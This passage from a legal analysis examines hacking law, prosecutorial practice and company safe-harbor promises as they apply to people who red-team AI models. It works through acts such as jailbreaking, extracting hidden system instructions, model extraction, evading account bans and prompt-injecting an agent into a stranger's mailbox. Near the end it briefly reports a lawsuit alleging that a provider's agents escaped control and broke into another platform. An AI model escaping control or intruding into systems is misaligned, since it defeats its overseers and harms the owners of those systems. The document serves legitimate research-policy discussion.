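Jailbreaking through the tester's own account (act A) is probably not an intrusion, because the provider has let the tester into the system and a refusal limits the model's output rather than access to the system. It could be an intrusion if the provider reserved a capability for verified customers and the tester bypassed the verification, because courts protect separate areas within a system.

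Extracting hidden instructions (act B) also fits Article 143bis poorly, since the model processes those instructions together with the user's messages. Article 143 fits better because it protects data, but it requires an intention to profit. Germany's section 202a has no such requirement, so Switzerland is safer than Germany for a noncommercial tester. Publishing the instructions carries a separate risk, because the Unfair Competition Act punishes anyone who discloses trade secrets obtained by spying if the victim complains.

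Model extraction (act C) seems to fall outside both articles, much as it does in Germany, unless the tester also gets past an access control.

The outcome is less certain for someone who returns after a ban (act D). As in Germany, an open sign-up page is weak evidence of special security, but under Swiss law deception can count as a way of getting past a barrier. Using a real person's identity is riskier than inventing a name, because since September 2023 it has been an offense to use someone else's identity to harm them or gain an unlawful advantage.

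Creating accounts to collect free credits might also be computer fraud under Article 147. Germann and Wicki-Birchler argue that this offense covers people who divert someone else's computing power, by analogy with a case in which a phone's owner had to pay for another person's calls. Testers who pay for their accounts have a good defense to that charge.

Act E is legally risky for the tester because a stranger's mailbox is itself a protected system. The tester cannot easily blame the agent, since Swiss law already covers attackers who use an unwitting victim to get around security. If the mailbox contains medical information, reading it may also violate Article 179novies. The necessity defense would probably fail because the tester could have run the test with two accounts of their own.

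Article 143bis was written to cover acts like entering the provider's servers (act F). After the Gmail ruling, using a key is legally risky even if the tester found it by chance. If the key's owner pays for the tester's queries, the tester may also be liable for computer fraud. A claim of necessity is most plausible for a researcher who has concrete signs of a serious software bug, does only enough to confirm it, and reports it immediately.

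## How prosecutors have used their discretion

Hacking laws are broad enough to cover some well-meaning research, so what happens to a tester can depend on a prosecutor's decision. Prosecutors have dropped some cases against people who reported flaws and pursued others for years.

### Where prosecutors and companies choose

A case usually begins when a company goes to the police. The authorities decide whether to investigate and whether to ask a judge for a warrant to search the tester's home. If the evidence is strong enough, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, which ones, and sometimes in which court. The prosecutor can also settle the case or drop it.

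Federal prosecutors in the United States have wide freedom at each of these stages. German prosecutors must in principle investigate whenever there are concrete signs of a crime, but they can drop minor cases, sometimes in return for a payment. Dutch prosecutors can drop any case if they think prosecution would not serve the public interest.

Where prosecution requires a complaint from the victim, the company has some say in whether a tester is prosecuted. In Germany, the victim of a basic hacking offense has three months to file a complaint after learning of the offense and who committed it, and can withdraw the complaint later. A tester who explains what happened and deletes the data may therefore be able to persuade the company not to file a complaint, or to withdraw one. The company could also pressure the tester to keep quiet about the flaw. But German prosecutors can proceed without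 a complaint if they see a special public interest, so a deal with the company may not prevent prosecution.

American hacking law lets prosecutors bring charges without a complaint from the victim. In two of the best-known cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), they prosecuted even though the organization whose rules the defendant broke had not asked them to.

### United States v. Drew

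In 2008, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles treated a breach of a website's terms as a crime. They alleged that Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, and others had created a MySpace profile for a fictitious 16-year-old boy and used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter. The "boy" then turned on Megan, who killed herself the same day. Missouri prosecutors had found no state law that covered the conduct. The Los Angeles office could bring the case because MySpace's servers were there.

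The jury acquitted Drew of the felony charges, which required an intent to cause emotional distress, but convicted her of misdemeanor unauthorized access. In *United States of America v. Lori Drew* (2009), Judge George Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California set that verdict aside. He accepted that terms of service can define what access a website authorizes. But he reasoned that if every deliberate breach were a crime, the law would be unconstitutionally vague, because it would give the police and prosecutors no guidance on which breaches to pursue. It would cover a lonely person who lied about their height, a parent who used the site to sell Girl Scout cookies, and Megan herself, who was younger than the site's minimum age of 14.

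Wu also noted that the law did not require a complaint from the website's owner, and that MySpace had not made one. His decision to acquit Drew ended the government's case, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Issues Opinion Overturning Lori Drew's Conviction*.

A prosecutor would struggle to bring *Drew* today because of *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's current policy. But the case shows how a tragedy can pressure prosecutors to try a new reading of the law when no other offense fits. If someone used a researcher's published jailbreak in a deadly attack, prosecutors might feel similar pressure to charge the researcher.

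### Aaron Swartz

In late 2010 and early 2011, Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, used MIT's network to download about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. That was 80% of its database, according to MIT News' *FAQ on report to President Reif regarding MIT and Aaron Swartz*. He was not testing security. MIT staff found a laptop under a cardboard box in a wiring closet and called the campus police, who contacted a local detective. The case became federal because the detective brought along a Secret Service agent.

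A grand jury indicted Swartz in July 2011 on four felony counts, one of wire fraud and three under the CFAA. In September 2012 a second indictment raised the total to 13. MIT never asked for a prosecution, and prosecutors did not consult it about the charges. MIT stayed neutral, which an internal review later criticized as a missed opportunity for leadership. JSTOR had settled its own dispute with Swartz before the first indictment.

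Swartz refused to plead guilty to any felony, according to a case study from Harvard Law School. None of the prosecution's offers guaranteed that he would avoid jail, though one would have let him argue against a jail sentence. He killed himself in January 2013, three months before his trial was due to begin.

Carmen Ortiz, the US Attorney in Boston, defended her office in *Statement Of United States Attorney Carmen M. Ortiz*. She acknowledged there was no evidence that Swartz had acted for financial gain and that his conduct did not warrant the severe punishments the law allowed. Her office had proposed to recommend six months in a low-security setting, and she said it had never sought the maximum.

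The maximum sentence matters in plea talks. A defendant facing 13 felony counts has to compare a few months in jail under a plea deal with the possibility of many years after a trial, and some people will give up a good defense to avoid that risk. An AI tester would face the same choice if a prosecutor divided their prompts into separate counts of hacking and wire fraud.

### Andrew Auernheimer

Auernheimer's case was closer to security research. In 2010 Daniel Spitler discovered that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the serial number of the owner's SIM card. He wrote a program to guess the numbers, and Auernheimer helped him improve it. The program collected 114,000 addresses in a few days. Auernheimer contacted journalists while it was still running and gave the full list to a reporter at the website Gawker, which published a few of the addresses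 in redacted form. AT&T fixed the flaw as soon as reporters told the company about it.

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and conspiracy to violate the CFAA. They turned the CFAA charge from a misdemeanor into a felony by alleging he had acted to further a violation of New Jersey's computer crime law. A jury convicted him in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. Spitler, who had pleaded guilty, received probation.

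An appeals court threw out Auernheimer's conviction in April 2014 because the trial should not have been held in New Jersey. Judge Chagares explained in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014) that the two men had worked from Arkansas and California, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. The only link to New Jersey was that about 4% of the addresses belonged to its residents. Auernheimer left federal prison the day of the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'*, and the government did not retry him.

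The court did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime. But in a footnote about the New Jersey statute, Chagares observed that no evidence at trial showed the program had got past a password or other code-based barrier, and that it had collected information AT&T published by mistake. An AI tester who finds a provider's data similarly exposed could cite the footnote, but it is not binding.

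The tester would be in a better position than Auernheimer because they collected less data. Auernheimer could have proved the flaw with a few email addresses, and he did not need to give anyone the full list.

### The 2022 charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department replaced its 2014 policy on CFAA charges. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, said the department was directing prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research.

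The policy is section *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's internal rulebook. It defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer only to test for, investigate or fix a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. The prosecutor should decline the case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so.

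A separate part of the policy covers terms of service and applies whether or not the defendant is a researcher. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. Such services include those that let people register, free or paid, without human intervention, as most consumer chatbots do. Prosecutors also may not argue that a user's permission ended automatically when the user broke a rule.

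A charge of exceeding authorized access requires that code or configuration divide the computer into areas, and that the defendant entered an area that was unconditionally off limits to them. The barrier does not have to work well. According to the policy, technology often "permits" illegal access despite the owner's efforts to prevent it.

Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the section recommends in writing against a charge, the prosecutor may have to notify the Deputy Attorney General. If the charge is exceeding authorized access, the prosecutor needs the Deputy Attorney General's approval to go against the section's advice. These rules make it harder for a single office to try out a theory like the one in *Drew*.

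| Act | Does the terms-of-service part help? | Does the research part help? |
|---|---|---|
| A: jailbreak | Yes, on an ordinary account | Seldom needed |
| B: hidden instructions | Probably, unless the text counts as a separate area | Yes, if the leak is a security flaw |
| C: model extraction | Yes, on an ordinary account | Only for testing a security flaw |
| D: return after a ban | Not after a clear personal ban | Only for testing a security flaw |
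| E: another person's data | No | Only if the test is designed to avoid harm |
| F: provider's servers | No | Yes, for careful testing of a security flaw |

Act D is less clear than the table suggests. Under the policy, prosecutors are not to charge conduct such as using a pseudonym on a site that forbids it. But the policy treats people as unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked their access, for example through an unambiguous written demand that they received and understood. A letter telling a named researcher to stay away would meet this standard, but an email closing one account for "suspicious activity" might not.

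### Does the policy cover behavioral flaws?

The definition of research seems to leave out most work on behavioral flaws. But a tester could argue that "security" applies only to "flaw", so any kind of "vulnerability" counts. The definition also mentions "safety", and a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon is plainly a safety problem.

This argument is harder to make because the department took the definition from a 2021 copyright rulemaking on security research. The narrow scope of that rulemaking led to the 2024 petition on AI bias, so it would be odd for the same words to cover bias here. Research on dangerous jailbreaks has a better claim to be covered than research on discrimination or factual errors, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on this argument for either.

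The distinction between security research and other research often doesn't matter, because the rule on terms of service protects someone who studies a model's answers through an ordinary account. It matters once the provider bans them. A banned researcher who returns to look for a security flaw can still invoke the research part of the policy, but one who returns to finish a study of racial bias probably cannot.

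Prosecutors also weigh factors such as how sensitive the system is and how much harm the conduct caused, which would usually favor a careful AI tester. But the policy gives deterrence more weight if the case involves a novel technique or "a new or expanding area of criminal activity", and a prosecutor could describe almost any attack on an AI model that way.

### What the policy does not do

The policy governs charges but leaves investigators considerable freedom. It recommends that prosecutors consult a local computer crime specialist at important stages of an investigation, but does not require them to do so before a search. A researcher could therefore lose their computers for months before a prosecutor declines to charge them under the policy.

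Federal prosecutors' discretion has no effect on a company's lawsuit or on state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. Federal prosecutors consider, among other factors, whether another jurisdiction is likely to prosecute effectively, so declining a case might mean leaving it to a state.

The policy also gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the U.S. Department of Justice can change it at any time. It was still in the Justice Manual in May 2026, marked as last updated on May 19, 2022, and the department does not appear to have announced a replacement since. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a tester who relies on the policy in 2026 needs it, or something similar, to stay in place until 2031.

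### Modern Solution

The most important recent prosecution in Germany began in June 2021. A freelance programmer was investigating a software problem for a customer of Modern Solution, a company that connects small online shops to large marketplaces. He found that Modern Solution's program contained a password to a database on the company's servers, with the names, addresses and account details of around 700,000 shoppers. Every customer's copy contained the same password.

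Scherschel recounts in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that the programmer went to an e-commerce blogger after the company proved uncooperative. The company then closed the security hole and reported both of them to the police. Prosecutors dropped the case against the blogger. In October 2021 police searched the programmer's home and confiscated all his work equipment.

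The courts disagreed about whether he had committed a crime. In June 2023 the local court in Jülich refused to open a trial because the data had not been effectively protected. The Cologne prosecutors could have stopped there, but they appealed, and a higher court in Aachen ordered the trial to go ahead. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted him. He lost an appeal in Aachen that November and another in Cologne in July 2025. His conviction became final on September 15, 2025, when the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint, without giving reasons.

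The programmer was fined €3,000 plus the costs of the proceedings, Scherschel reports in *Modern Solution*. According to the same article, the company told the police that he was working on competing software and wanted to harm the company, so it may not have seen him as a well-meaning researcher. He insisted that he had opened the database only to find the bug affecting his customer.

The Aachen court said the defendant could have avoided liability by disconnecting as soon as he saw other people's data, but he took screenshots instead. This is the most awkward part of the case for testers, because a company is more likely to take a report seriously if it comes with proof, and in Germany that proof can also establish the offense. A tester in act E or F who sees a stranger's data would be wise to disconnect at once and describe the data from memory, even though the report will be less convincing.

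Prosecutors also treated a decompiler, a common tool that turns a finished program back into readable code, as a sign of bad intentions. But investigators could show only that the programmer had used one after the access in question.

### Lilith Wittmann

In May 2021, Lilith Wittmann examined CDU Connect, an app that campaigners for Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) used to record voters' opinions. The World's *A massive security flaw exposed in Germany* (2021) reports that she got in within a few hours. She told the party about the flaw, and the party filed a criminal complaint, but the case ended well for her.

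The CDU's account of its complaint changed. The World reported that the party had named Wittmann in the complaint and later said it had withdrawn it. A spokesperson maintained that the complaint had not been directed at her, according to PortSwigger's *Christian Democratic Union spokesperson says police report was not directed*. The Chaos Computer Club announced that it would no longer cooperate with the party. A company that reports a researcher can therefore lose the goodwill of those most likely to warn it about other flaws.

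The authorities then closed the investigation, reasoning that the hacking offense did not apply because the data had been openly accessible online, according to netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort: Lilith Wittmann*. The outcome owed as much to luck as to leniency, because if the app had contained a password like Modern Solution's, the prosecutors would have had a plausible case. They could have pursued it even after the party withdrew its complaint if they saw a special public interest.

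### The Dutch criteria

The Dutch prosecution service has had a published policy on people who report security flaws since 2013, and revised it in 2020. The Netherlands has no statutory exemption, so the conduct can still be a crime, but prosecutors ask three questions before deciding whether to take action:

- Did the person act in an important public interest?
- Was the conduct proportionate, meaning that the person did no more than was needed to show the flaw?
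- Could the person have used a less intrusive method?

In February 2013 a Dutch court fined Henk Krol, a politician, €750 for opening patients' files on a medical laboratory's website. In 2012 someone had given him a login that a patient had overheard at a clinic. He used it to open the files, printed some of them and took the story to a broadcaster. The court accepted that exposing the weakness served the public, but found that he had looked at more files than necessary and had not given the laboratory enough time to respond before going to the media.

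In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, "maga2020!". He tried to warn Trump's team and the American authorities. Twitter and the White House disputed that he had accessed the account. Dutch prosecutors concluded in December that he had, but that he met the criteria for ethical hacking, and they did not charge him.

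Gevers, like the Modern Solution programmer, kept evidence of his access and spoke to the press. Their cases ended differently largely because the German courts focused on whether a password protected the data, while the Dutch prosecutors considered why Gevers had guessed a password and how far he went afterwards.

The Dutch questions suit AI testing fairly well because they don't depend on the flaw being a security flaw. Someone who got past a ban to show that a chatbot endangered suicidal teenagers could argue that they served a strong public interest. But the policy was written for security reports, so prosecutors might not apply it the same way to AI testing. Someone who read a stranger's mailbox in act E would probably fail the third question, because two test accounts would have shown the same flaw. The policy also only guides prosecutors' discretion, and they may investigate first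 to find out whether a tester meets the criteria.

### The students in Malta

In October 2022, three computer science students in Malta emailed the company behind FreeHour, an app for sharing student timetables, to report a flaw that exposed users' personal data. They gave the company three months to fix it before they published their findings, and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. In November police arrested them, strip-searched them and took their computers.

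The company said it had reported the matter to the authorities on legal advice and did not want the students punished. Prosecutors still charged the students, along with a lecturer who had looked over the email. In 2025 the government backed a presidential pardon.

The students had followed the usual steps of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but a deadline combined with a request for money can look like extortion to someone who has never seen a bug bounty. AI testers can reduce this risk by leaving money out of the first message unless the company advertises rewards. The case also shows that a company may be unable to stop an investigation once its report has started one. A provider might report an intrusion because it has to tell a data protection authority about exposed data, and the police might then pursue the case even if the provider wants it dropped.

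### The cost of an investigation

The Modern Solution programmer lost his work equipment in 2021 and spent almost four years in litigation, which was probably worse for him than the fine. Wittmann was never charged, but she had to raise €2,000 in donations for a lawyer's deposit, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Data privacy*. The Maltese students spent more than two years under suspicion.

A search can be especially damaging to an AI researcher. The seized computers may hold unpublished results, other people's confidential reports and the only record of how the researcher ran the tests, which is also the evidence of good faith. A university might suspend the project, and freelancers may lose clients who don't want the police to have their data.

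People who are investigated or charged but not convicted can get only limited compensation. Germany can pay them for financial losses from a search or seizure, but it can refuse if they brought it on themselves through gross negligence. In the United States, a federal defendant who wins can recover legal fees only if the government's position was vexatious, frivolous or in bad faith, which is hard to show.

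Some investigation is unavoidable, since a thief can also claim to be a researcher. But the police don't always need to start with a search. If a tester has reported a flaw under their own name, investigators could first read the correspondence and ask for an explanation. A search makes more sense when there are signs that the person kept data, demanded payment or is likely to destroy evidence.

These cases are also weak evidence of how often investigations happen. Journalists tend to cover the most outrageous ones, and the German justice ministry knew of only a handful of proceedings. The risk to any one careful tester is probably low. But even a small chance of losing one's computers and paying a lawyer for years can deter someone who gains nothing from reporting a flaw. According to heise online, there are credible accounts of German researchers who kept flaws to themselves for this reason.

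### One act, several countries

In March 2021 a federal grand jury in Seattle indicted Tillie Kottmann, a hacker from Lucerne, Switzerland, now known as maia arson crimew, on charges of conspiracy, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors alleged that Kottmann and others had used stolen keys and passwords to copy source code and internal files from dozens of companies and government bodies, and had published data from more than 100. Kottmann had openly cited motives including curiosity and opposition to intellectual property. The alleged conduct was very different from reporting flaws privately, but the case shows how borders affect a prosecution.

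Several countries can claim jurisdiction over the same act. Switzerland can prosecute someone who typed the commands there, and the United States can prosecute the same person if the servers or victims were there. France might also claim jurisdiction if the data belonged to a French company.

Someone who has been finally convicted or acquitted in one Schengen state generally cannot be tried again in another for the same acts. The Schengen area includes Switzerland and most of the EU. The United States is not part of that arrangement, but extradition treaties often bar extradition after a judgment in the requested country.

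Switzerland does not extradite its citizens without their written consent. Its treaty with the United States lets it refuse to extradite citizens if it has jurisdiction to prosecute them, which it usually does when they acted from Swiss soil. Kottmann has therefore been able to stay in Switzerland, but would risk arrest by traveling to a country that might grant an American extradition request. Germany also refuses to extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU.

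These rules protect only a country's own citizens, and many AI researchers in Europe work abroad. An Indian researcher at a Swiss university would need other grounds to fight extradition. EU citizens arrested in another member state have somewhat more protection. Under the Court of Justice's 2016 *Petruhhin* ruling, that state must normally give the person's home country a chance to take over the prosecution before extraditing them.

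The most useful ground for AI testers is the usual requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. An American request over an ordinary jailbreak (act A) would probably fail in Germany or Switzerland, since it is unlikely to be a hacking offense in either. Breaking into a server (act F) is a crime in all three countries. The outcome for act D is harder to predict. American prosecutors could call a false name fraud, and a European court would then have to consider whether its own fraud law covered an account the tester paid for.

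Even if Switzerland would never extradite a researcher, its police can still search the researcher's home and seize their computers for a foreign investigation. Swiss police searched Kottmann's home a few days before the indictment, at the request of the American authorities running the investigation from Seattle.

### No known prosecution of an AI tester

No prosecutor in the United States, the EU or Switzerland appears to have publicly charged anyone for good-faith adversarial testing of an AI model. In one of the nearest recent cases, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the company's own testing, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times and had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A state's lawsuit against a provider offers little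 evidence of how a prosecutor would treat an outsider.

One likely reason is that providers rarely need the police. They can close an account in seconds, while a criminal complaint takes time, draws attention to the flaw and may anger other researchers. Acts A to C also don't fit the hacking offenses well. Most of the people in the cases above had accessed other people's data or a company's internal files, which AI testers usually don't need to do.

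The lack of cases offers researchers only modest reassurance. Investigations can stay secret for years, and prosecutors seldom announce that they have dropped one. Prosecutors may also become less patient as attacks on AI systems do more damage. The first AI tester they charge is more likely to be someone who exposed a stranger's data or ignored a personal ban than someone who jailbroke a chatbot and reported it.

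## Promises by AI companies not to punish researchers

Even without a new law, a provider can protect the people who test its models by publicly promising not to sue them, as many companies already do for security researchers. But most of the promises AI companies make today don't cover jailbreaks or other tests of how a model behaves.

### How a promise works in law

The most valuable part of a promise is usually permission to test the system, because a tester with the owner's permission has generally not committed the offense of unauthorized access. That permission can help the tester against prosecutors as well as the company. The code-hosting service GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bug bounty rules as "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and California's computer crime law.

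A researcher who has permission to access a system may still face a claim for breach of contract, so GitHub adds a limited exemption from its site policies. It also waives DMCA claims for bypassing technical protections on products in the program, and promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations.

A promise is also useful evidence. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors consider whether a person intended to do good-faith research, and a tester who kept a copy of the company's rules and followed them can show that intent more convincingly.

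It is less certain that a researcher could enforce a promise in court. An American court may treat the promise as an offer that the researcher accepts by working within the stated rules. If it does not, it can sometimes still hold the company to a clear promise that the researcher reasonably relied on. Both arguments are weaker if the company reserves the right to decide whether its promise applies.

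### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments, one of which is a legal safe harbor. A company offering it would not sue or threaten to sue anyone who did good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized, give up DMCA claims and waive any terms that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

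The proposal covers any flaw in the system, including every kind of output that the usage policy forbids. Researchers would have several duties in return:

- test only the systems the company has included;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or harming other users;
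- not deliberately access other people's data, and if a flaw exposes it, stop, report it immediately and delete all copies.

Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that companies should not be the sole judges of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgment for themselves.

The second commitment, the technical safe harbor, concerns account bans. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate those it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

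This is harder to implement than a promise not to sue, because the company has to distinguish researchers from criminals during testing. One solution in the proposal is for universities, nonprofits or public bodies to decide in advance who qualifies. Each organization would have API keys that the provider could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary, to give researchers access to social media data.

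Alternatively, the company could review suspensions after imposing them. It would publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions on applications and appeals, and ideally let outsiders review those decisions.

Advance approval would probably prevent more interruptions than appeals would, but a university that is responsible for misuse may be cautious about whom it approves. A freelancer may find no organization willing to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also recognized that companies could choose only a few partners or exclude their critics. Appeals are open to more people, but a researcher could lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

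*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that safe harbors would not help criminals, because the protection depends on following the rules. This is convincing for lawsuits, since the company could still sue anyone who broke the rules. It is less convincing for bans, which are meant to stop harm before it happens. That is a good reason to have someone independent check who qualifies.

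### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer now

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI's general disclosure policy now leaves the detailed rules to its bug bounty page, so researchers should check that page before relying on the 2024 change.

In 2023, OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bug bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the program's page, quoted by TechTarget. The safety program OpenAI opened in March 2026 partly reverses this exclusion. It accepts reports of prompt injection, leaked proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

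Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, but jailbreakers can apply to some private programs. OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological risks permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, defined here as those that get a model to answer a whole set of biosafety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement, which could limit what they publish.

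Anthropic's public promise is narrower than the 2024 proposal. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty rules also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. In both documents, Anthropic nevertheless invites people to email it jailbreaks, with enough detail to reproduce them. Someone who does so may be sending Anthropic evidence that they breached its terms without being covered by its safe harbor.

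Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over in-scope research if it decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The bounty rules do not declare the research authorized under hacking law, waive the terms of service or rule out an account ban. They also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws. Read strictly, this requirement removes the protection when researchers need it most, because someone who may have broken a hacking law may also have broken the requirement.

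Anthropic asks participants to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their HackerOne username. This helps distinguish participants from attackers, and Anthropic could use the same method to protect jailbreak researchers from automatic bans.

Anthropic has also run programs specifically for jailbreaks. It limited one in 2025 to invited testers. In 2026, it opened a HackerOne program for reporting ways to make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. The announcement of that program does not mention legal protection.

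| Act | OpenAI's programs | Anthropic's programs |
|---|---|---|
| A: jailbreak | Private programs only | Outside the main bounty; separate program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| B: hidden instructions | In scope if they expose OpenAI's proprietary information | Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to prevent their extraction |
| C: model extraction | In scope only if a flaw exposes proprietary information | Not mentioned |
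| D: return after a ban | Flaws that let people evade bans are in scope | Not mentioned |
| E: another person's data | Reliable prompt injection is in scope | Compromising other people's accounts is forbidden |
| F: provider's servers | Security program | In scope, with as little intrusion as possible |

A flaw can be in scope even if some ways of testing it are not allowed. For example, OpenAI wants reports of methods for evading bans, but that doesn't entitle a banned researcher to use such a method to finish an unrelated study.

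Google started a separate bug bounty for AI products in October 2025. It covers attacks that make a product take unwanted actions or leak private data, but Google directs people who find jailbreaks and other content problems to the feedback tools in its products.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20 as standard wording that its customers can adopt. It supplements an older safe harbor for security research, the Gold Standard. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

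The new framework covers both attempts to bypass safeguards and studies of unintended outputs, so jailbreaks and many other tests for behavioral flaws should qualify. Its main commitments and the principles in HackerOne's guidance on safe harbors are as follows.

| Commitment or principle | What it does for a tester | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith AI research is authorized | Provides a defense to a hacking claim | Applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls |
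| No legal action | Rules out the company's own lawsuit | Does not bind anyone else |
| Limited exemption from the terms | Provides a defense to a contract claim | May not prevent an account ban |
| Support against third parties | Helps show that the company allowed the research | Does not stop the third party's claim |
| Protection by default | Covers work done before the tester submits a report | The tester must still disclose the flaw ethically |
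| No unilateral decision on good faith | Stops the company from being the only judge | If the two sides disagree, they look to best practices, not to a named arbitrator |
| No retroactive withdrawal | Protects research already done | The company can change its position on future research |

This comes close to the legal part of the 2024 proposal, and goes further than Anthropic's policy on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. The biggest gap is account bans, since HackerOne's descriptions don't mention suspensions. A tester could still argue that a company breaks its promise if it bans someone for violating a term from which they were exempt.

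Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but in May 2026 the entry for the AI safe harbor on its bounty program was blank. The entry for the older Gold Standard was also blank, although Anthropic (2026) had adopted that standard for the disclosure program it was closing at the time. OpenAI started its bounty program on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, and Google runs its own.

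pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an unofficial count, found the older safe harbor, the Gold Standard, in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account. The AI version may spread more slowly because companies have to choose it themselves, while HackerOne turns the Gold Standard on by default for new programs.

### The EU code's promise not to retaliate

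Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators by legal or technical means, such as lawsuits or account bans, for testing the models or publishing their findings.

The evaluators must meet five conditions:

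- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally access or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use the access in ways that could seriously endanger the public.
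- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone, though disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure must not let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. This is much better for researchers than Anthropic's bounty rules, in which Anthropic asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline. Anthropic has signed the code, so it would need a different procedure for evaluators who rely on the code.

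The main weakness of the promise is that it seems to protect only evaluators a company has accepted, because it comes directly after the rules on selecting them. Companies choose evaluators from applicants, using criteria they must publish. A researcher who only opened an account could argue that they are also independent, external and evaluating the model, but relying on that argument would be risky.

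The code's scope is narrow too. The chapter concerns models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and focuses on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A jailbreak that helps people make weapons fits that focus well, but a study of bias in hiring advice may not. A company also doesn't have to provide this access for a model that meets the code's test for being as safe as an earlier one.

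OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the relevant chapter, on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, and the code does not give researchers a right to sue. An evaluator who suffers retaliation could complain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the companies, but that might not restore their account in time to finish the study.

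### What a promise cannot cover

A company can waive only its own rights. If a tester reads a stranger's messages, the stranger may have a privacy claim regardless of what the company has promised. Most programs avoid the problem by forbidding testers to access other people's data.

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. If the promise gave permission in advance, prosecutors may be unable to prove unauthorized access, but a promise only not to sue doesn't change whether the access was a crime. Where the law requires a complaint from the victim, the company can sometimes prevent a prosecution by not filing one.

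A promise from the model's maker may also cover only part of a test that involves several companies' products. HackerOne's safe harbor covers only the AI systems of the company that adopts it, and OpenAI requires people who test how its agents connect to third-party tools to follow the third parties' terms.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic reserves the right to change its bounty policy at any time, but vulnerabilities "disclosed prior to any update" remain under the earlier version. A researcher who tested under the old rules but had not yet reported the flaw might lose the old protection. HackerOne's approach is safer for researchers because protection begins when the research takes place.

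These promises also would not prevent less formal consequences. In a talk about the 2024 proposal, also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker mentioned that researchers fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies whose models they test. It would be hard to prove that a company had rejected an applicant because of such testing.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

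The October 2026 dispute over Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems shows how much can depend on the details of a promise. According to 凤凰网, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through other companies' commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales.

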